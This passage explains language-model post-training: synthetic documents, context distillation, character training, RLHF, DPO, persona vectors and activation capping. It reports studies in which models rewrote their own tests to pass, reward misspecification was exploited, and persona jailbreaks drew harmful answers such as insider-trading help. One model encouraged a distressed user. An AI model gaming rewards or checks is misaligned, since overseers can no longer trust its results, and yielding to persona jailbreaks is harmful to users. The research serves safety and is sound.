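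What a model learns from a statement also depends on the order of its parts. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on a sentence saying that a certain man was the mayor of an invented town. Afterwards, the model was no more likely to give the man's name when asked for the town's mayor. The training had raised the probability of the town given the name, which is a different prediction from the name given the town.

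In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic later tried this with a vaguer and more worrying behaviour, the tendency to get a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of invented documents described Claude as prone to this, and another said that Claude never does it. Neither set contained a demonstration. The team trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, using about 92 million tokens of the favourable documents and 150 million of the unfavourable ones.

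In the largest model, the unfavourable documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the favourable ones lowered it to 3.5%. In a Haiku model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the unfavourable documents and fell to 2.9% with the favourable ones. However, one model did not get worse with the unfavourable documents, and another did not improve with the favourable ones. The marking was imprecise, because a language model judged criteria such as whether a text was pretentious.

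In the largest model, the favourable documents had the side effect of increasing reasoning about maximising reward, from 0.5% to 2.2% of responses. Some of these documents described following the user's intent as the best way to earn reward, so training on them still made the model more likely to bring up reward.

Post-training then removed most of the harm. In coding tasks, the model trained on unfavourable documents had tried to overwrite its own tests in 0.09% of cases, and realistic post-training reduced this to zero or nearly zero. Milder effects sometimes survived, more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The documents also made the models somewhat less capable. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and say they used an unusually large amount of text. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) mixes such documents with ordinary web text and tests general knowledge and mathematics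 before and after training.

### Training a prompt into the weights

A developer who already has a good prompt can use it to produce the training examples. In prompt distillation, also called context distillation, a model answers many questions with the prompt, and a copy of the model learns to give the same answers without it. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with their fourteen invented conversations. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the model with the prompt as the teacher and the copy as the student.

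Suppose a prompt raises C from 1% to 6.9%, as in the earlier example, and we train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. The gradient for each token is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which gives 0.042 for A, 0.017 for B and −0.059 for C. The gradient for C is much smaller than the −0.99 from a single example of C, and it falls to zero when the student's probability of C reaches 6.9%. Training on answers sampled from the teacher gives the same gradient on average, because only about 7% of them are C.

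The teacher's answers may contain text that the student would never write itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student instead writes its own responses without the prompt, and training moves its token probabilities in those responses towards the teacher's. Both methods need a separate training run for every new prompt, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out.

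### Character training

AI companies use related methods to give their assistants a character. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, traces the practice at Anthropic to Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell of Anthropic described a process in which the model writes questions relevant to a desired trait, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. In late 2025, a researcher got a Claude model to reproduce long passages of a document about Claude's character, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. Lambert says that the public literature had barely explored character training by mid-2026.

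Maiya, Bartsch, Lambert and colleagues published the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on eleven characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answered the same questions without it. Direct preference optimisation then made the larger model's answers more likely relative to the trained model's own. The partly trained model next wrote about itself in 10,000 reflections, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. It was then trained on this text with SFT.

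Training changed the style of the answers more than their content. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refused in one sentence. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but both declined to help. The models also came to avoid traits that the constitutions hadn't mentioned but that were opposed to the desired ones.

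Maiya and colleagues tested whether the characters would persist by adding instructions to stop role-playing and answer as the model's real self. A separate classifier then tried to identify the character from the response. Models given a character by a system prompt often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant, while trained characters were more likely to remain recognisable. This is good evidence that training had changed the model's default character. It is weaker evidence of how well a character resists other instructions, because a model whose default is now sarcastic can obey a request to be itself by staying sarcastic.

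In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model had to respond to "Tell me more". The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama after the first stage of training and 0.95 after both. Qwen rose from 0.66 to 0.86 and Gemma from 0.84 to 0.95. The lower scores fit the idea that an early reply in the default voice makes later replies more like it, and the self-written text seems to have reduced that effect.

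The paper reports no loss of general ability except in the malicious character, but its results are more mixed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character and to 47.9% with one whose constitution calls for candour and hard truths. Qwen also gained more than ten points on a test of common sense, so these scores may partly reflect a change in how the model handles the test formats.

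*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes an SFT stage based on a constitution of 35 articles. It uses no system prompt, so the model has to learn the character from the responses alone. Early trials with a standard system prompt gave very similar results. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trains a model to show a persona when answering questions about one topic, then measures how often the persona appears in answers about others. With full fine-tuning, the rates on the trained topic and on other topics often followed a consistent relationship, which was a straight line once the researchers had converted each percentage to a position on a bell curve. A developer could use a few measurements to estimate how often the persona will appear on other topics, including those where it is unwanted.

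## Fine-tuning with rewards: reweighting what the model already says

Supervised fine-tuning requires examples of good responses, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a score, or reward, for each response the model writes. For chatbots, the rewards often come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Researchers call this RL from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answers instead, which is called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

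### The objective and its solution

If training maximised the average reward and nothing else, the best possible model would write only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Both assign probabilities to whole responses to a prompt. β (beta) sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given departure from π₀.

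To find the best π, we write both terms as one sum over all responses y, where r(y) is the reward:

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β):

−β × Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / ( π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The products π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

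In terms of π*, the objective is

β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. Li and Liu (2026) derive the same formula with calculus in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*.

Suppose that A, B and C are now whole responses, with the same starting probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With β at 1, the formula multiplies 0.70 by 1, 0.29 by e and 0.01 by e³, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives probabilities of about 41%, 47% and 12%. With β at 0.5, the exponents double and the probabilities become about 10%, 31% and 59%.

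A model that always wrote C would earn a reward of 3, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 1, its total would be −1.6, compared with 0.32 for the starting model and 0.52 for the optimum.

The ratio between two responses' probabilities changes by a factor that depends only on β and the difference between their rewards. C starts out 70 times less likely than A, but its reward is 3 higher, so it overtakes A once exp(3/β) exceeds 70, which happens when β falls below about 0.71. Li and Liu point out that a rare response can therefore suddenly become common, and that this is easy to mistake for a new ability.

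### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model gives the prior probability of each response, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

Unlike a prompt, a reward can depend on the response itself. To get stories without violence, a developer could replace exp(r/β) with 1 for peaceful stories and 0 for violent ones. The result is the same as discarding the violent stories and leaving the others in their original proportions, but training aims to build it into the weights.

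Korbak and colleagues use this to separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A developer can choose the wrong target, or choose a good one and fail to reach it. They also argue that RLHF works because of the KL term rather than reward maximisation. Without the term, models degenerate into repetitive text. Some methods that minimise a divergence without RL also do about as well as RLHF.

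Later practice makes the second claim less certain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and that PPO, the standard RL algorithm, already limits the size of each step. Some RLVR methods have dropped the penalty. For these methods, π* is at best a rough guide to where training ends up.

Korbak and colleagues also say that their account doesn't yet explain why the average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does predict this pattern when the starting model's rewards follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is s, the optimum gains s²/β in reward at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. But a model halfway through training need not be the optimum for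 any β.

### Responses the model never writes

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. The softmax gives every response a probability above zero, but training can reward only the responses that the model actually writes.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, describes how a common algorithm called GRPO works. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

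If all eight answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the chance of getting a success to reinforce in 16 attempts is about 1 in 62,500. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this limit, because the model doesn't have to write the examples itself.

### Learning from pairs of responses

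Preference optimisation can reach the same target without a separate reward model or RL. The best-known method is DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which Maiya and colleagues used in their character training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which begins by solving the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β × log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β × log Z

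DPO assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ( r(w) − r(l) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here w is the response that the person chose and l is the one they rejected. Because both answer the same prompt, β × log Z is the same for both and disappears from the difference. The unknown rewards can then give way to the probabilities of the model in training, which leaves an error that ordinary gradient descent can reduce:

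−log σ( β × log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − β × log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) )

In the example, the rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C imply that people prefer C to A 95% of the time, C to B 88% of the time and B to A 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons in these proportions and a β of 1, the error is lowest when the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 41%, 47% and 12%. C is then about 11.9 times as likely as it was at the start, and A is about 0.59 times as likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ by 3, which is also the difference between the rewards for C and A.

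The equivalence depends on the data. If every person in the sample preferred C to A, no finite difference in reward would fit the data perfectly. Training could keep reducing the error by pushing A's probability towards zero, and β would no longer hold the model near its starting point. The DPO paper reports results similar to or better than existing RLHF methods. It does not establish how well DPO models handle unfamiliar prompts, or whether a slight decline in performance late in training was a sign of over-optimisation.

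### When the reward is wrong

A reward model only approximates what people want. Korbak and colleagues note that the people who compare responses often disagree, with agreement rates of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. Reward models also misjudge some responses, and a model in training can learn to exploit these errors.

Suppose C should get a reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 3. The table shows the best possible model for several values of β.

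| | A | B | C | Average reward as scored | Average reward deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| β = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 2.07 | 0.31 |
| β = 0.25 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 2.98 | 0.01 |

Mild optimisation helps because B really is better than A. Stronger optimisation shifts the model towards the error. The deserved reward then falls sharply while the score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the worst model in the table.

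The KL penalty limits the damage by limiting all change, good and bad, and doesn't distinguish B from C. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports experiments in which explicit KL penalties let a model earn a higher score at the same KL divergence but didn't increase the true reward. Automatic checks also miss some errors. For example, a program that compares final answers gives full marks to a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

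### Loss of variety

RL can make a model's responses less varied even when the reward is accurate. Without a penalty, any probability the model gives to a response that earns less than the maximum reward lowers its average reward. Korbak and colleagues cite reduced fluency or variety in translation, summaries, stories, dialogue and code.

Whether this is a fault depends on the task. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, there is little reason to want the model to write others. A developer who needs ten different story ideas could also reward variety directly instead of keeping the model close to web text. Korbak and colleagues reply that even tasks with a single best answer benefit from a spread of probabilities, because the spread shows how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

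The KL penalty preserves some variety. In the example, the model with a β of 0.5 still writes A about one time in ten. Another way to preserve variety is to loosen the clipping rule, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times the token's probability at the start of the update. DAPO, a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, raises it to 1.28 times. Under the usual limit, a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the update stops pushing it up, so rare tokens gain probability slowly. When Meng and colleagues compared the two limits on a 7-billion-parameter model, the higher one left the model less certain of its next token and promoted more tokens that had been unlikely at first.

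### Where the probabilities change

Meng and colleagues also measured how much RL changes each next-token distribution. They took solutions written by an RL-trained model and, at every position, compared its probabilities with those of the base model given the same text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

M is the average of P and Q. Unlike KL divergence, this measure gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Adding 2 to C's logit in the original three-token example gives about 0.013. A shift in token probabilities from 70%, 29% and 1% to 10%, 31% and 59% gives about 0.31. The study counts anything above 0.1 as high.

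The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B and problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and over 98% with SimpleRL, a more restrictive GRPO method. These figures exclude tokens too unlikely for the sampling rule to pick, but estimates that included them showed a similar pattern. The changes were largest near the start of a solution, where the model chooses an approach, and rose again slightly at the end.

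At most of the unchanged positions, the base model was already confident, as with numbers and operators in the middle of a calculation. There is little reason for these predictions to change in a model with any competence in mathematics. The sparsity of the changes therefore comes partly from the mathematical text, though SFT changed many more positions in the same kind of text.

That comparison isn't entirely fair to SFT, because its 42,000 examples came from a different model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas RL trained the model on its own writing. Examples closer to the model's own style might have produced sparser changes. A separate comparison used equal amounts of data and training steps for both methods. SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as RL did, and those of a 7-billion-parameter model about 7 times as much.

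Even at the positions with high divergence, RL mostly reordered the base model's most likely tokens. The RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

### Swapping a few tokens

To test whether these few changes cause the improvement, Meng and colleagues generated solutions with the base model but used the RL model's choice of token wherever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens this actually changed and their share of the response.

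| Test and RL method | Tokens changed | Base model alone | Base model with changed tokens | RL model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% | 12.7% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% | 32.0% |

In the reverse experiment, putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to below 8.3%. For DAPO, 173 tokens lowered it from 44.8% to below 8.5%. Many of the substitutes looked as reasonable to a human reader as the tokens they replaced, but led the model to worse solutions. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token choice explains the gain from fine-tuning.

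This is strong evidence that the gain depends on a small share of the tokens, but weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability. The software used the RL model at every position to decide where to step in, so the base model never had to find the critical points itself. A sequence of individually plausible tokens can also be one that the model would almost never produce, because the probabilities multiply. If the base model gave each of the 38 tokens a 30% chance, it would make all 38 choices unaided about once in 10²⁰ attempts. This isn't its chance of success, since other choices can also lead to correct solutions.

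### Eliciting abilities or creating them

Researchers disagree about whether RL only brings out abilities that the base model already has. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Rare successes become likely when k is large. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

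According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. This suggests that RL helps a model find solutions more reliably but adds few new ones. Other studies link the gain in reliability to a loss of variety. The idea is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining.

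*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after RL. The base model solved 23.5% of these problems in a single sampled attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests a prompt-like intervention and finds that fixing only the first two tokens of the response could bring a base model's performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart.

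A high pass@k doesn't prove that a model can reach the answer by reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. School problems are also easy enough that a base model can probably solve all but a few of them given enough attempts. In the same study, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% with another 2,000 steps of training after progress seemed to have stopped, and its conclusion allows that long training can modestly improve reasoning.

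Other researchers report that RL does create abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves simple skills that a model can already perform sometimes, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it couldn't produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time would complete a 30-step solution about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it would succeed about 21% of the time.

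*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities inside the network and identifies 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper concludes that RL built these features from scratch. But they could also have existed earlier, either too weak to detect or serving some other purpose.

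*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that RL only reorders likely tokens. Its method, RLRT, processes each of the model's correct solutions twice, once with only the problem in the context and once with a known correct solution added. RLRT gives extra credit to the tokens that become less likely when the known solution is added, which reinforces the points where the model succeeded without following that solution. These tokens often include words that open a new line of thought, such as "wait" and "another".

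Kim and colleagues repeated Meng and colleagues' measurements on 30 problems that the base model usually failed. At positions with high divergence, models trained with ordinary GRPO kept about 80% of the base model's most likely tokens, while RLRT kept only about half of the top 20. RLRT also turned tokens with an original probability below 0.1% into the most likely choice more than ten times as often as the other methods did.

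Given 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base solved 10 before training, 12 after GRPO and 19 after RLRT. For a Qwen3-8B model that had already been post-trained, average accuracy on the same test was nearly equal, at 70.2% with GRPO and 70.6% with RLRT. All the experiments were in mathematics.

These results show that RL can move beyond the base model's most likely tokens, but they don't settle whether it creates new abilities. Kim and colleagues also compared RLRT with other RL methods at up to 256 attempts per problem, but the elicitation argument concerns what the base model can do with that many attempts. An unlikely token may also be an unusual way to begin a step that the base model could already perform.

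Li and Liu propose settling such cases by asking what a model can practically produce with a given amount of sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours within this support more reliable, even ones that were very rare at first, and creation if it brings new behaviours within reach. They expect creation mainly when RL is combined with something that changes how the model finds solutions, such as a search program, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information.

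Their definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because the answer depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The 30-step solution is out of reach with a thousand attempts but not with ten billion. A claim that RL created an ability should therefore state how many attempts the base model had. By that standard, the evidence for elicitation is good for short training runs on small open-weight models, but it is much less informative about long runs that combine RL with search and tools.

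Li and Liu also object to treating the dispute as a contest between RL and SFT. A fairer test would use the same successful solutions for SFT that RL finds and reinforces, instead of ordinary human examples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on a stronger model's solutions does increase the number of problems a model can solve with many attempts. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, a developer may therefore do better to start with a stronger model's examples and use RL once the model succeeds often enough to earn some rewards.

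## How personas are represented inside the model

Post-training may draw out a character just as it draws out abilities. Marks and colleagues call this idea the persona selection model. During pretraining, a network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and fictional robots. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. A chatbot's replies are mostly the network's predictions of what this character would say.

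Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Andreas (2022), janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025). Janus and nostalgebraist are pseudonyms.

### Training examples as evidence about a character

The theory extends the mixture account from prompts to training. Each process τ is now a character, and each training example is evidence about which character the Assistant is. Suppose the network assigns 99% probability to the Assistant being a serious expert and 1% to it being a joker. A training example contains a flippant reply that the joker would give half the time and the expert 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the joker's probability rises from 1% to about 34%. The joker's other habits also become more likely, even in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training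 a model to write insecure code can make it malicious elsewhere.

Real training takes small gradient steps and needn't match Bayes' rule. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't quite support the strictest version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the network already predicts.

Some evidence that the network bases the Assistant on human characters comes from odd things that assistants write. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why a developer would reward such claims, but a network that draws on human characters might well produce them. In the sugar example, though, the network could just be repeating a phrase without representing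 any character, because humans write the articles about sugar cravings and often say "our ancestors". Measurements inside the network are more informative than examples like these.

### Computing a persona vector

If a network represents a trait in its activations, we can look for it by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this comparison in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one that encourages a trait such as sycophancy and one that discourages it. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues describe the set-up as five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which give 200 responses.

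The software records the activations in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the network adds its output. It averages them over the tokens of each response, and then over all responses of the same kind. The persona vector at a given layer is the difference:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

For example, if the activations had only three numbers, the averages might be (2, 0, 1) with the trait and (1, 0, 3) without it. The persona vector would be the difference, (1, 0, −2). In a real model, the vector has thousands of numbers.

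To strengthen the trait, an engineer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations, h, as the model generates each token:

h ← h + m × v

A positive m strengthens the trait and a negative m weakens it. If we added the vector just before the last matrix, it would add the same amounts to the logits for every prompt, so it might always add 1 to C's logit for each unit of m. Engineers usually add it in a middle layer instead. The remaining layers then process the changed activations, so the effect on the logits also depends on the text.

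*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the effect with a vector for "evil". At a strength of 0.5, the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical but is still mostly helpful. At 1.5, the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

Feng and colleagues computed ten vectors, one for each end of five personality traits. For nine of them, the measured trait changed almost exactly in proportion to the steering strength. Engineers can also combine vectors. Adding the "outgoing" and "inventive" vectors raised the scores for both extraversion and openness.

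### Prompts and training data move the same vectors

*Persona Vectors* reports that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all shift a model's activations along the same persona vectors. Marks and colleagues consider this the paper's main finding for their theory. They take it as a sign that training also works like conditioning, with the training examples serving as evidence about the Assistant.

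A developer can also predict how strongly a response will show a trait before the model writes it, by measuring how far the activations lie along the trait's vector at the last token of the prompt. A similar measurement on training examples can flag those likely to change the model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

Developers can add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data. The gradient formula for supervised fine-tuning suggests why this works. If the added vector already makes the example tokens likely, their gradients are small, so training changes the weights less. The developer then removes the vector, which also removes the trait.

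A shared direction is only partial evidence that prompting and training do the same thing. Two changes can move the activations equally far along one vector but differ in thousands of other directions. Training may also change the weights in ways that show up only with other inputs.

### Mapping 275 roles

A persona vector describes one trait. *The Assistant Axis* instead maps a large set of characters and locates the default Assistant among them. The study covers three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, it answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, and another language model judged whether each answer was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations for the in-character answers for each role, separately for full and partial role-play,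 which produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

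The researchers define the Assistant Axis with a simpler calculation, which should also work in models where the main direction turns out to be something else:

Assistant Axis = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean activation across the roles

Researchers steered the models along the axis to find out what it does. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

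The team also tested steering towards the Assistant, using 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering significantly reduced the harmful answers. In most cases the models still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless.

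### The axis before post-training

The persona selection model predicts that a base model already has something like this axis. To check, the researchers used the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models. They gave the base models the start of a sentence, such as "My job is to", and generated 400 completions at each steering strength.

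Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions about supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer about a religious or spiritual purpose. When the sentence began "I would describe myself as", the completions mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind, more often. Before post-training, the direction therefore seems to have stood for a helpful kind of person. The researchers think it became associated with being an AI later.

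The researchers also repeated the mapping with Gemma's base model and found nearly identical main directions. This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the base model read answers that the post-trained version had written in character rather than playing the roles itself. Any good predictor of text should distinguish a bard's speech from a consultant's. The steering experiment is better evidence because steering changed what the base models wrote.

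### Drift in ordinary conversations

The researchers tested whether a model stays near the Assistant end of the axis by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. All three target models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

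A reply's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Replies tended to be near the Assistant end after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and far from it after emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience. Replies can still drift steadily over a long conversation, because each message builds on what came before.

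One conversation with Qwen shows the same effect in reverse. It began with a jailbreak that cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's activations started far from the Assistant end. The user then asked for several practical explanations, which moved the activations back toward that end. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but when the user asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated attempts.

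Distance from the Assistant also moderately predicts harmful answers. The team prompted models with the 275 roles and followed each first reply with one of 440 harmful questions. The correlation between the first reply's position and the rate of harmful answers had an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful answers. Distance isn't the only factor, since the demon gives more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

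### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every reply, including those that were fine. Activation capping steps in only when the activations fall too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min( h · v − τ, 0 )

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the activation's position along it, and τ is now a threshold. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2 × v, which raises the position to 5.

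The researchers applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is also roughly the Assistant's average position. The cap reduced harmful responses to the persona-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

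Since the attacks had originally succeeded at least 65% of the time, at least a quarter of them still worked. The team also chose the layers and threshold that did best on these same tests, so results on new attacks may be worse. The 60% figure doesn't measure harm in therapy-like conversations, for which the paper offers only case studies. In one, a simulated user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged the idea. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Llama recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

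All the users in the multi-turn drift experiment were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier system or used step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also say treating the Assistant as a single straight line is probably a simplification. Together, all the directions in their map explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats.

### Adding steering to context

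A developer may use a prompt and activation steering at the same time, and would like to know how their effects combine. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that they add up in log odds:

log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here, b is the starting log odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the context. The fitted constants a and γ (gamma) set how much steering and examples count, respectively. The exponent 1 − α makes each example count for less than the one before, unlike in strict Bayesian updating on independent examples.

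The formula has the same structure as the softmax. If the activations represent a persona along a straight line, adding a vector to them adds a fixed amount to the persona's log odds. Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so 16 examples add 4 to the log odds. The table shows the probability that the model answers as the persona would.

| Examples in the context | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
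|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Without examples, steering at a strength of 1 has almost no visible effect. With 16 examples, the same steering raises the persona's probability from 12% to 50%. A safety test with a short prompt could therefore miss a vulnerability that appears suddenly in a longer one. According to the formula, the persona becomes more likely than not at 36 examples without steering, 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2.

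Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. The context contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as the persona would. The model then responded "Yes" or "No" to a new statement. The correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 at steering strengths that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Correlations for two other small models and Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

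The fit is excellent, but the formula's four constants were fitted separately for each persona. The test shows that the formula can estimate how a persona already measured will behave at missing steering strengths, not that it can predict how a new persona will behave. It was also fitted to averages over many contexts, so it is less informative about any single conversation. For traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

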